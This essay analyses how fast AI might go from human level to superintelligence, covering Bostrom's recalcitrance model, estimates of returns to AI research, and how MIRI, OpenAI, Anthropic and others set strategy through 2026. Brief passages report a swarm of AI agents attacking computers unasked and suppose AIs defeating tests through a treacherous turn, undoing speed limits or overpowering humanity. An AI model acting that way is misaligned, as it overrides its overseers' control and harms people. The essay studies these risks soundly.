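Bostrom imagined a human-level AI that becomes superintelligent by reading a vast library in a few weeks. In her reading group, Grace asked why such an AI wouldn't have read most of the internet already, while it was less capable and still learning to read. She asked the same about hardware. If extra computers are cheap and useful, the developers should be using them before the AI reaches human level. She expected developers to exploit every source of improvement they could find before then, which would leave little for a sudden jump at the end.

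One of her readers suggested that an AI might become able to use these resources all at once, perhaps because anything below human level can't really read. But the same reader recognized that this sudden ability would itself need explaining.

Grace was right about text. Models learned to understand it gradually, by processing more and more of it. The best language models of 2019 had already learned from a large sample of the web, but *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) describes them as barely coherent. Chan and colleagues expect the supply of internet data to grow too slowly to support even the current rate of AI progress after 2028. Developers now rely more on problems with checkable answers, where a model learns from which of its own attempts succeed.

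She was also largely right about hardware. The computing power used in the largest training runs has grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2010, according to MacAskill and Moorhouse. At that rate it grows more than three-million-fold in ten years. Bostrom imagined a program running on a personal computer, whose developer could multiply its hardware a thousandfold for a million dollars. No developer of a leading model could do that now. But Bostrom also allowed that the first human-level AI might already need expensive supercomputers.

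But one kind of hardware overhang remains. Training a large model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it, so the machines that trained it can then run a great many copies. Chan and colleagues estimate that if AIs reached expert level at today's running costs, a single leading developer could already run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands that leading companies employ. Grace's argument doesn't remove this overhang, because developers who use all their hardware for training can still use it afterwards. In Bostrom's terms, though, the copies would increase optimization power rather than lower recalcitrance, and the increase would be gradual if AIs took over research one task at a time.

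### Arguments that leave out the speed

Bostrom also suggested that an AI's general reasoning might improve unnoticed until it overtook the AI's specialised techniques. Fodor (2018), in *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2*, called this circular. Once general reasoning has overtaken the other techniques, the whole AI improves at the same pace as that reasoning. If the reasoning doubles in ability every two years, so does the AI, and Bostrom gives no reason to think the pace is fast.

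Fodor similarly complained that even if the village idiot and Einstein are almost the same point on a scale of intelligence, that doesn't tell us how long an AI will take to get from one to the other. A commenter replied that distance on the scale should at least be correlated with time. That is fair, but a correlation is far too weak for us to judge whether the AI would take a month or ten years.

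Grace gives a better defence of Bostrom in her comments. She noticed that both arguments are about how people might mistake low recalcitrance for high. On that reading, they explain why decades of slow visible progress don't prove that further progress will be slow. They can weaken the evidence for a slow takeoff, but they aren't evidence for a fast one.

Bostrom's third suggestion was that programmers might lack a single key insight. Fodor found this "grossly implausible" for something as complex as human intelligence, and thought it inconsistent with sixty years of slow but steady progress. Commenters disputed how steady the progress had been. One quoted Christiano, who had looked for historical examples and found no really good ones. He said people had almost always found key insights long before they needed them, or found them in a weak form and then improved them. His best example of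 a sudden jump was nuclear weapons, because nuclear reactions release far more energy than chemical ones.

The record since then looks more like steady accumulation. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that OpenAI's GPT-4 was trained with 100,000 to a million times as much effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) as GPT-2, which came about four years earlier. A missing insight could still cause a jump later. Even if all of Fodor's objections succeed, they count mainly against a takeoff of hours or days, so the "medium" part of Bostrom's "fast or medium" verdict would still stand.

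### Whether ideas are getting harder to find

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad makes a more general case against rapid growth. He argues that growth over many orders of magnitude is an extraordinary claim and that its defenders have not met the burden of proof. He compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easiest fish are caught first. Each billion inflation-adjusted dollars of drug research produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s, but less than one by the 2000s.

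Thorstad also disputes the assumption behind the falling curve in Box 4, that constant effort had been doubling computing power every 18 months. The research effort needed to double chip capacity rose eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014. He concludes that hardware has become more recalcitrant, and that on Bostrom's model this would not produce even exponential growth.

The eighteen-fold figure undermines the assumption of constant effort, but Thorstad's conclusion doesn't follow. Bostrom defined recalcitrance as effort per *unit* of improvement, while the figure measures effort per *doubling*. If capacity doubled every two years from 1971 to 2014, the last doubling added about one and a half million times as many transistors to a chip as the first. Since that doubling took eighteen times the effort, the effort per added transistor fell more than 80,000-fold. An AI whose research ability grew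 in step with transistor counts would therefore accelerate sharply, even though each doubling took more work than the last.

Thorstad's better argument is that ability doesn't grow in proportion to transistor counts. He cites a study by Neil Thompson and colleagues of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. In all five, exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in performance. As with chess ratings, this result depends partly on the scale used to measure performance. Thorstad invites anyone who prefers another scale to name one that shows exponential improvement and explain why it matters.

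A defender of Bostrom could answer that once an AI can do research, twice the hardware runs twice as many AI researchers, regardless of how the AI's chess score changes. The copies will sometimes duplicate one another's work, so their output may not double. Economists can try to measure how much output rises and how quickly the remaining ideas get harder to find.

### Recalcitrance in a form that economists can measure

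The measure they use is the returns to research effort, or r. Let S be the efficiency of AI software, which doubles when a new method gives the same performance with half the computing power. Let E be all the research effort so far. Then r is the number of times S doubles each time E doubles:

S = E^r

In Thorstad's figures for chips, capacity doubled about 21 times while research effort doubled about four times, so the same calculation gives an r of about 5.

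To connect r with Bostrom's formula, suppose that AIs do all the research on a fixed stock of computers. Software that is twice as efficient can then run twice as many AI researchers, so the effort going in at any moment is proportional to S. In suitable units, dE/dt = S, and differentiating the equation above gives

dS/dt = r × E^(r − 1) × S

Because E = S^(1/r), this becomes

dS/dt = r × S^(2 − 1/r)

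Bostrom defines recalcitrance as effort divided by the rate of improvement, so here it is proportional to S^(1/r − 1). If r is 1, recalcitrance is constant and growth is exponential. If r is above 1, recalcitrance falls and growth accelerates. If r is below 1, recalcitrance rises and each doubling takes longer than the last, though progress need not stop.

The falling curve in Box 4 is the limit as r becomes infinite. With any finite r, total effort has to grow by the same factor for each doubling of efficiency. A team of constant size therefore takes longer to achieve each doubling than the last, whereas Bostrom assumes in his example that the team never slows down.

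### Estimates of r

Eth and Davidson's *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) concluded from past data that the feedback loop could overcome diminishing returns. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) was more cautious. It reviewed a 2024 study by Erdil and colleagues, which it called the most detailed so far on returns to software research (r), and judged that r might be high enough for hyperbolic growth but that the evidence was "not conclusive". It still advised preparing for that possibility.

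Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated r for computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language models. Their central estimates, as Chan and colleagues report them, lie between 1.2 and 1.9. All of these would mean acceleration, but the uncertainty ranges are very wide and include values below 1. Ho and Whitfill also distrust their data, because they had poor measures of both the research effort and the resulting improvement.

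Small errors in the data can change r a great deal. If software efficiency triples every year and research effort doubles, r is about 1.6. But if the researchers missed some of the effort and it actually grows 3.2-fold a year, r is 0.94, below the threshold.

Forethought started from similar data on research inputs and software improvements, then adjusted for limits on computing power and for AIs becoming smarter as well as more numerous. This gave an estimate of about a 60 per cent chance that progress would accelerate. Forethought also estimated that when AIs first take over all the research, before any further feedback, software progress would become 2 to 32 times as fast as in 2020 to 2024, with a median of 8. It calls its model a "back-of-the-envelope calculation" and puts little faith in the specific numbers.

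The initial jump in speed may matter more than whether r is above 1. MacAskill and Moorhouse report that the computing power needed to train a model to a given level falls about threefold a year, so efficiency doubles every seven and a half months. If full automation makes this eight times as fast, the next doubling takes about four weeks. The table shows how long ten doublings, roughly a thousandfold gain, would then take for different values of r.

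| r | Recalcitrance as software improves | Each doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Rises in proportion | Twice as long | 81 years |
| 0.8 | Rises slowly | 19% longer | 23 months |
| 1 | Constant | The same | 9 months |
| 1.2 | Falls slowly | 11% shorter | 6 months |
| 1.9 | Falls faster | 28% shorter | 3 months |
| Infinite | Falls in inverse proportion | Half as long | 8 weeks |

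If r is 0.8, progress doesn't accelerate after the initial jump, but the thousandfold gain still takes less than two years. A company that could already run the equivalent of millions of researchers could then run the equivalent of billions, which is arguably close to Bostrom's endpoint. So the values of r in the middle of the table, from 0.8 to 1.9, give a moderate takeoff on both sides of the threshold.

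None of the rows gives a takeoff of days. Even with infinite r, takeoff takes eight weeks, or two if the initial jump is 32-fold. Going from human level to superintelligence over a weekend would require a much larger initial jump than Forethought estimates, or a kind of progress that this model leaves out.

The figures in the table also depend on r staying the same and the software having room to improve. Chan and colleagues calculate that if r stayed between 1.2 and 1.9, and nothing else slowed progress, AI progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half. The room for improvement matters more at the lower end of that range, because by the equation above, a thousandfold gain in efficiency makes progress about 26 times as fast if r is 1.9, but only about three times as fast if r is 1.2.

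### Computing power, people and waiting

A million AI researchers might achieve little without computers to run experiments on. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how well research labour can replace computing power. They estimated the elasticity of substitution between the two, which is high when a laboratory can easily make up for a shortage of one with more of the other, and close to zero when it needs both in fixed proportions, as a haulage firm needs lorries and drivers.

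In Whitfill and Wu's main model, researchers and computing power were strong substitutes, so a shortage of computing power would not prevent an intelligence explosion. Their second model allowed for experiments that need more computing power as the leading AIs grow. In that model the elasticity of substitution was about zero, so extra researchers would be of little use without extra computers. Whitfill and Wu had limited data on research computing and wages, and could not say which model was right.

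How hard AI is to improve depends partly on whether ideas that work in small models usually work in large ones. If they do, researchers can test thousands of ideas with little compute, but if only full-sized experiments are informative, researchers have to wait until enough computers are free. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small experiments and that better research might improve the extrapolations, but they call the evidence mixed.

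Tasks that AIs can't do are another possible bottleneck. Thorstad points out that speeding up nine-tenths of a process makes the whole at most ten times faster. If only one-hundredth of the work still needed people, the limit would be a hundredfold. An AI that can do new kinds of work therefore raises the limit, while more copies of the same AI bring a laboratory closer to it.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) builds this distinction into an economic model. Each advance in technology gets more AI research out of the same computers and also shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do. The first effect can't sustain an explosion by itself if the remaining human tasks are essential. In a related model by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, which covers hardware as well as software, an explosion is possible despite such tasks if automation advances fast enough.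 Nobody has good data on which tasks will take longest to automate.

Training a leading model can take three months or more, which is as long as all ten doublings take in the row for r = 1.9. Companies can avoid some of the wait by improving a model after its main training, and more efficient methods would shorten the training. But to match the lower rows of the table, AIs would have to make most of their gains without waiting for a new model to be trained in the usual way.

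### How close AI is to the crossover

The crossover comes when an AI puts more effort into improving itself than everyone else does. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the closest look at one company's progress towards that point. It produced the estimate that led Lifland and colleagues to change their forecasts. METR spent eleven weeks on the assessment between August and October, examining internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees.

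METR estimated that Anthropic's scores on a combined index of benchmarks have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did over the previous year and a half, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of it to AI.

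Readers can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. And the estimate covers well-specified tasks, where AIs tend to do best.

Lifland and colleagues infer that AI alone was making Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast. Whether that puts the company past the crossover depends on how you count contributions to progress. If they add up, AI supplies 0.7 of every 1.7 units, or 41 per cent, which leaves the company just short of the crossover.

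But Bostrom's definition counts effort, and extra effort usually has diminishing returns. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of automation, cites an estimate from the development of the chess program Stockfish, which implies that doubling the number of people makes progress only about 32 per cent faster. If AI research were similar, going 1.7 times as fast would take 3.8 times the effort. AI would then be supplying nearly three-quarters of that effort, and the company would be well past the crossover. The Stockfish estimate may not apply to Anthropic, but it shows that a company could pass the crossover without anyone noticing a sharp change.

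We also can't infer recalcitrance from the speed-up alone, because METR's headline figure measures progress but not the effort behind it. Chan and colleagues explain that estimating r would require data on how companies divide their research spending between people, computers for experiments, and computers that run AI researchers. They want governments to consider requiring companies to report these figures.

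Companies' own figures suggest that AIs are working with less supervision. Anthropic reported that the share of its research and development work that AIs completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August. Asking staff how much AI helps them is less reliable. In a May review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) found that a staff survey provided little evidence, partly because of its small sample and the framing of its questions. METR's earlier research had also shown that people struggle to answer such surveys accurately.

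Tests on ordinary research work suggest a larger remaining role for people. Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, gave AIs its staff's tasks, such as graphic design and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported in October that the two best models scored 65 per cent on average. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including the two that led Epoch's index of benchmarks, and found that none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings.

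These results are compatible with METR's. AIs can greatly speed up a laboratory by doing well-defined work while people choose the projects and judge the results. If AIs remain weak at choosing and judging, those tasks become the bottleneck, and the speed-up should level off. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Chan and colleagues concluded in September that the productivity gains had not yet reached the threshold for an intelligence explosion but were probably approaching it.

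### From past returns to superhuman research

All the estimates of r come from a period when people did nearly all the research and AIs were below human level at most of it. Even the highest central estimate is far from infinite, which makes Box 4's falling curve look extreme. The estimates give some reason to expect acceleration if AIs take over research soon, but much less evidence about the tenth doubling after that. An r of 1.5 could fall below 1 once AIs had found the easiest improvements, or rise if they discovered a better way to build AI.

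Whitfill and Wu hope to run randomised trials, which could narrow the estimates for present-day research by showing how much progress slows when researchers have less computing power. Trials with today's researchers still couldn't test the ideas that only a superhuman researcher would find, and Bostrom's argument depends on recalcitrance staying low all the way from human level to strong superintelligence.

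Thorstad gives an example of how badly such an extrapolation can fail. World population grew exponentially or faster for much of the twentieth century, and a well-known 1960 model projected that the trend would lead to an infinite population in 2026. Growth slowed instead, and demographers now expect the population to level off at around 11 billion by 2100. The 1960 model was based on centuries of population data, whereas nobody yet has data on research by AIs far above human level.

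## What organisations did with each version

Organisations working on AI had to make plans long before anyone could estimate recalcitrance, and many published their reasons. If Bostrom's hedging changed the practical conclusions, plans made after 2014 should differ from earlier ones, and the organisations should give uncertainty about takeoff speed as a reason.

### The Singularity Institute changes course

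At first, the Singularity Institute meant to start the takeoff itself. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky proposed a seed AI that would improve itself "to the level where it can decide what to do next". In 2004 the institute still described itself as a nonprofit "devoted solely to creating the Singularity", in a passage a blogger copied into *[Prospective] The Singularity Institute* (2004). The plan fitted the default scenario of 2001, in which it mattered enormously who built the first AI to take off.

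By 2011 the Singularity Institute (later MIRI) had a broader aim. Its mission in the *Strategic Plan* was to "ensure that the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence benefits society", which left open who would create it. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the institute was also tentative about whether an intelligence explosion would happen, and aimed to reduce the risk of a catastrophe "should such an event eventually occur".

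In 2013, the newly renamed MIRI gave up most of its public outreach to work on the mathematics of Friendly AI (MIRI, 2013). It explained that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone on the technical side, that good strategic research was hard to buy, and that mathematicians would look at a clearly stated problem whether or not they worried about AI. Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medallist, had commented on one draft result within hours. MIRI did not give takeoff speed as a reason for the change.

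*Superintelligence* influenced this decision a year before it came out, but only in that MIRI saw less value in publishing more explanations of its own while Bostrom was writing the book. MIRI left most of the outreach to institutes at Oxford and Cambridge, whose prestige it could not match.

Yudkowsky defended the new plan that October to Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. According to the transcript, Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014), he thought civilisation was not dealing with the problem, so MIRI's mission was to "just go do it". He had little hope of handing safety results to another project just before it destroyed the world, because its builders would have needed to design for safety from the start. He thought the right project didn't have to be "in MIRI's basement", but its builders had to be far more worried than those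 of any project he could see.

Luke Muehlhauser, who ran MIRI, already supported the same plan as Yudkowsky, though he was less confident in the forecast behind it. He said that Yudkowsky's probability was concentrated on certain developments, while his own was more spread out. He favoured technical work partly because he expected it to produce strategic insights that nobody would reach through armchair reasoning, and partly because the work attracted very able people.

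In *Our mid-2014 strategic plan* (2014), published the month before *Superintelligence*, MIRI reported that AI researchers were starting to ask what they and their students could work on, and it wanted to have an answer ready.

### What Bostrom recommended

Bostrom's advice in the last chapters of *Superintelligence* is mostly about the order in which technologies arrive, cooperation between projects, and who should benefit.

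Bostrom argues that people should speed up technologies that reduce existential risk and slow down those that increase it. For example, he would rather have superintelligence before advanced nanotechnology, because superintelligence could help people survive nanotechnology, while nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safe. This argument is the same whether takeoff lasts a day or thirty years. But he also tentatively concludes that faster progress in computer hardware is undesirable, partly because it makes a fast takeoff more likely. That conclusion does depend on how dangerous a fast takeoff would be.

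Bostrom recommends collaboration because teams in a close race are tempted to skimp on safety. Collaboration is useful whether takeoff is fast or slow, because a fast takeoff makes the prize for winning larger and a slow one leaves more teams close enough to compete.

Bostrom's "common good principle" says that people should develop superintelligence "only for the benefit of all of humanity". A company might promise, for example, to share any annual profits above a trillion dollars. Such a promise matters most if one project wins, because governments could tax several competing companies but might be unable to tax a singleton. But the promise costs a company almost nothing while such profits are remote, so even someone who thinks a single winner is unlikely has reason to ask for it.

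Bostrom's hedging most influenced his advice in the final chapter. He was often unsure whether an action would help or do harm, so he favoured work that should be useful in a wide range of scenarios. He singled out strategic analysis and building a community of capable people who take the problem seriously. Someone certain of a hard takeoff next decade would probably favour more specific work.

Bostrom's institute took up this programme. In 2018 Allan Dafoe, who led its work on AI governance, published a research agenda covering the technical landscape, the politics of AI and ideal governance, with the speed of progress as one question among dozens. In 2020 the institute's researchers developed the profit-sharing idea into a detailed "windfall clause", under which a company's obligations depend on the size of its profits relative to the world economy, regardless of how long the takeoff lasts.

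### What Open Philanthropy needed to believe

Karnofsky was sceptical of Yudkowsky's institute for years. In a conversation that GiveWell (2011) published, he asked Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, whether it had produced any papers or tools likely to make AI friendly. Tallinn replied that its most important contribution by far was pointing out the problem. At the 2013 meeting, Karnofsky's main questions were whether MIRI should try to build its own AI, whether its technical results would be useful, and whether it was attracting the right people.

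Karnofsky later led Open Philanthropy, which became one of the largest funders of AI safety work. When it made the subject a priority in 2016, he argued that there was at least a 10 per cent chance of "transformative" AI, meaning AI with effects on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, within twenty years. His argument was about when the change would begin, which Bostrom had hedged most heavily. It relied on only a modest chance of an early start, and it would justify the grants even if the change then took decades.

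### OpenAI's case for starting early

In February 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published *Planning for AGI and beyond*, the clearest case of a company drawing a different strategy from the open question of takeoff speed. Altman treated the date of artificial general intelligence (AGI) and the speed of takeoff as separate unknowns. He wrote that many at OpenAI thought the safest combination was "short timelines and slow takeoff speeds", as quoted in a forum copy, *Sam Altman: "Planning for AGI and beyond"*.

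The preference for an early start is surprising, since a late, slow takeoff would give people even more time to experiment and adapt. Altman argued that an early start makes a slow takeoff more likely, because if companies build AGI before computing power becomes cheap and plentiful, there is less of an overhang for it to exploit. He also thought companies would coordinate more easily if AGI came soon.

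The plan therefore gives researchers less time before the takeoff in exchange for more time during it. Suppose that companies in 2023 can either hurry, reaching human-level AI in 2030 and superintelligence in 2034, or wait, reaching them in 2036 and 2037. Hurrying gives researchers 7 years before the takeoff and 4 during it, while waiting gives them 13 and 1. Hurrying is better only if a year of work during the takeoff is worth more than two years before it.

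Accepting an earlier takeoff in exchange for a slower one makes no sense on Yudkowsky's original view, because the takeoff will last days or hours whenever it starts. It could make sense on Bostrom's view, because he thinks speed depends partly on the overhang and so partly on what people do. But his view doesn't imply that the trade is worthwhile, and he had used the same worry about overhangs to argue for slower hardware progress. OpenAI's strategy needed extra claims about how the timing of takeoff affects its speed and how much a year late in development is worth.

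Altman argued that "a gradual transition to a world with AGI is better than a sudden one", so OpenAI would release successively more powerful systems to give people and governments time to adjust. Later it might seek independent reviews before training new systems and agree to limit the growth of computing power. He still expected progress to be fairly quick "in the final stages", and he wanted companies to slow down together at critical moments.

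Parts of the plan resemble Bostrom's closing advice. OpenAI then capped its shareholders' returns, and in its charter it promised to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that came close to AGI first. A typical trigger for this promise was a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

### Replies to OpenAI

Altman sent a draft to several critics, including Nate Soares, who ran MIRI at the time. Soares recounts in *Comments on OpenAI's "Planning for AGI and beyond"* that he did not expect gradual releases to do much towards "slowing down or smoothing out a foom". He also suspected that the argument for them was a rationalisation for continuing with enjoyable work. He thought that if early AGIs could give their owners a decisive strategic advantage, sharing access widely would be like putting a nuclear bomb in every household.

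Altman's draft said that releasing weaker systems would "avoid" a situation in which people have one shot to get it right. The published version said it would "minimize" such situations, but the plan to release weaker systems stayed the same. Soares thought Altman had generally reworded the text to allow for more views, including Soares's, without changing his own mind on the important disagreements.

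Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* raised a different objection that applies even if takeoff is gradual. It argued that someone who really wanted society to adapt would release one AI, wait until people had adjusted and researchers had learned what they could, and then release the next. OpenAI had instead released ChatGPT in November 2022, helped Microsoft launch a chatbot in February 2023, and planned to announce GPT-4 within months.

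The post then reconstructed some better arguments for going fast. Apart from the overhang, the most interesting was that a company with a two-year lead should wait to slow down until its AIs are nearly dangerous. Researchers would then have two extra years to work with those AIs, instead of two extra years to stop earlier chatbots from being rude. Astral Codex Ten was sceptical because OpenAI's rivals had matched each of its advances within months, so OpenAI might have no lead left by then. The plan also assumed that companies racing now would become "model citizens" later.

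A year later Altman seemed to contradict his own argument. Obsolete's *Sam Altman's Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI's Safety Strategy* discussed reports that he was seeking up to $7 trillion to make more AI chips. Even 1 per cent of that would nearly have doubled a year's spending on chip-making equipment. The contradiction isn't quite complete, because chips that companies use at once bring AGI closer without creating a stock of idle hardware. But they would still increase another overhang, the number of copies of an AI that its training computers can run once it is trained.

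OpenAI also gave safety research fewer resources than it had promised. Jan Leike, who had led its team working on how to control superintelligence, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Five people familiar with the team told Fortune (2024) that it had struggled to get computing power, although OpenAI had publicly promised it a fifth of what the company had secured.

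OpenAI nevertheless moved further towards the gradual view. By 2025, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*, it no longer expected AGI to arrive in one dramatic moment and wanted to learn about safety from present systems rather than plan for theoretical ones. But OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* suggested that safety research could help decide "whether the whole field should slow development" as recursive self-improvement came nearer.

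### A call to halt and a call to prepare

MIRI was moving in the opposite direction. It started new lines of research after changing its "overall picture of the strategic landscape" (MIRI 2017), and later expected to put policy and communications ahead of research (MIRI 2024). In 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. They want an international ban and suggest, as one possible threshold, that nobody should own more than eight of the best AI chips of 2024 without monitoring. They would also outlaw research into more efficient AI methods, which would limit the overhang that could build up during a ban.

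The book's argument, like the one on its companion website, depends on whether people can control AI rather than on how quickly AI improves. It needs the claims that developers cannot reliably choose what an AI wants and that at some point an AI becomes able to defeat humanity. Anything people learn about controlling AIs before that point has to work the first time after it. In the book's illustrative story, the AI gains a strong position in the world well before it makes itself vastly more intelligent.

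The speed of takeoff still affects how convincing the case for a halt is. In the 2013 conversation, Yudkowsky explained that you learn little about a system's first use in the real world by testing it ten thousand times in simulation, because the conditions are different. If takeoff is gradual, more of what developers learn from one AI should apply to the next. That would weaken the case for a halt, but an AI planning a treacherous turn could still defeat the tests.

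Forethought's agenda depends more openly on rapid progress. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by MacAskill and Moorhouse, argues that AI could bring a century of technological progress in a decade or less. Institutions would then have to deal with new weapons, disputes over who owns resources in space, and questions about the rights of digital minds faster than they normally work. MacAskill and Moorhouse reject leaving all this to a well-behaved superintelligence, because some choices will come before it exists. They recommend early work on preventing extreme concentrations of power and on AI tools that help people make decisions.

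Forethought's agenda is sensible for a takeoff of several years. If the takeoff lasted a weekend, few of the problems it covers would arise in time for anyone to work on them, and if it lasted a century, existing institutions might cope. The agenda is perhaps the best example of a plan for the moderate case, which Yudkowsky had largely left out.

### Slowing down in 2026

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They said that automating AI research would accelerate progress by an amount that was "hard to predict", but that there was "a real risk" that progress would outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They therefore asked the US government to support international work on tools for deliberately slowing development. This is close to Bostrom's position, because it leaves the speed open and recommends a precaution that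 this uncertainty justifies, even for someone who doubts the tools will be needed.

In September OpenAI reported that people still set its research priorities and decided whether to scale up or pause, although agents were doing much more of the work. According to Fortune (2026), more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours needed a person to step in at least once.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), published the same month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down. One reason he gave was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The other was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computers that nobody had asked them to attack. He thought a slowdown had made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach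 researchers much, and compared studying them to doing psychology experiments on bacteria. He now thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

Like Altman, Amodei valued time late in AI development much more than time early on. But Altman had used this to justify going fast, while Amodei thought the late stage had arrived.

In his next essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still rejected stopping or pausing AI development, partly because authoritarian states might build the technology first. But he wanted laws that would require risk assessments and outside testing, and limit how fast AI systems improve themselves. He also announced that Anthropic had postponed its next model's pretraining, the main stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data. According to the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym,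 2026), the delay was at least six weeks, from November to January, and was meant to improve security and alignment. Amodei said that no incident had prompted it. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reported that OpenAI echoed the call for guardrails.

In Bostrom's terms, the 42-day delay slightly lowers optimization power, because Anthropic's researchers have to wait longer for a better model to help them. In Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would put off dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though it thought the true figure might be slightly higher. The effect is small because the delay holds up only one part of the process, and Anthropic's other research continues with the models it already has.

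Amodei's proposed waiting period would do more, by barring a company from using a much more capable model to improve future models for 60 to 90 days after training it. Anthropic will try a 14-day version. Amodei called the idea "a control rod that limits the speed of the AI automation loop", which brings back Yudkowsky's old comparison with a nuclear reactor and his worry that an AI might push the rod back out.

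Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, applied both versions to the AI Futures Project's forecasting model. In that model, the 60-day rule delayed superintelligence by about four months and the 14-day rule by 37 days. The wait applies to each new AI model, but it has a limited effect because research continues with the previous one, which is only slightly worse. Lifland's estimates are similar, as expected, since they are based on the same forecasting model. Even the delay from the 60-day rule is well short of the year or two that Amodei hoped for.

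Critics responded to these numbers in different ways. Lifland welcomed the waiting period but still wanted a pause and an international agreement, since making the risk very small would probably take many years. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compared Amodei's policy to slowing a car from 90 to 85 km/h in fog near the Grand Canyon. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objected that Amodei asserts without argument that competent and fairly cautious companies can make the risk very small.

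A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had simply finished one round of pretraining and now needed its computers for the next stage. Another pointed out that Anthropic was also moving many researchers from improving models to safety work. That move would reduce optimization power more directly than the delay, provided the safety work didn't also make the models more capable.

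### Whether the argument or the technology changed the plans

| Organisation or writer | Takeoff speed assumed | Action | Explicit link to speed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singularity Institute, 2000–2001 | Very fast | Build a Friendly AI first, with safeguards | Yes, for the safeguards |
| MIRI, 2013–2014 | Not given | Mathematical research | No |
| Bostrom, 2014 | Fast or moderate more likely than slow | Order technologies, collaborate, share benefits | Only for some, such as hardware |
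| Open Philanthropy, 2016 | None needed | Fund safety research | No, linked to onset |
| OpenAI, 2023 | Open, but quick at the end | Build early and release gradually | Yes |
| Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025 | None needed | Halt development | No |
| Forethought, 2025 | A century of progress in a decade or less | Prepare institutions now | Yes |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Already accelerating | Slow down | Yes |

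The dates fit the idea that Bostrom's version opened up new strategies, but they fit equally well with the idea that deep learning did. Deep learning, the training of large neural networks, began to produce striking results around 2012 and transformed the field over the same years. Amodei writes that he joined the field in 2014, the year of Bostrom's book, because of the progress he had seen. Altman explained in a note to his 2023 plan that OpenAI had changed its structure after finding that scale mattered more than expected and that it needed more money than a nonprofit could raise. He also noted that AGI now seemed to require so much computing power that the world would know who was building it. This reason to doubt a secret takeoff in a basement came from experience with large models.

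Deep learning can't be the whole explanation, though. In 2023 Altman and Soares were looking at the same technology, and they drew opposite conclusions partly because they disagreed about whether gradual releases could smooth out a takeoff. It is hard to tell how much this disagreement affected OpenAI's decisions, since the company also had commercial reasons to release products. Anthropic's delay is somewhat better evidence of sincere belief because it went against the company's commercial interest, but it lasted only a few days, so the company gave up little.
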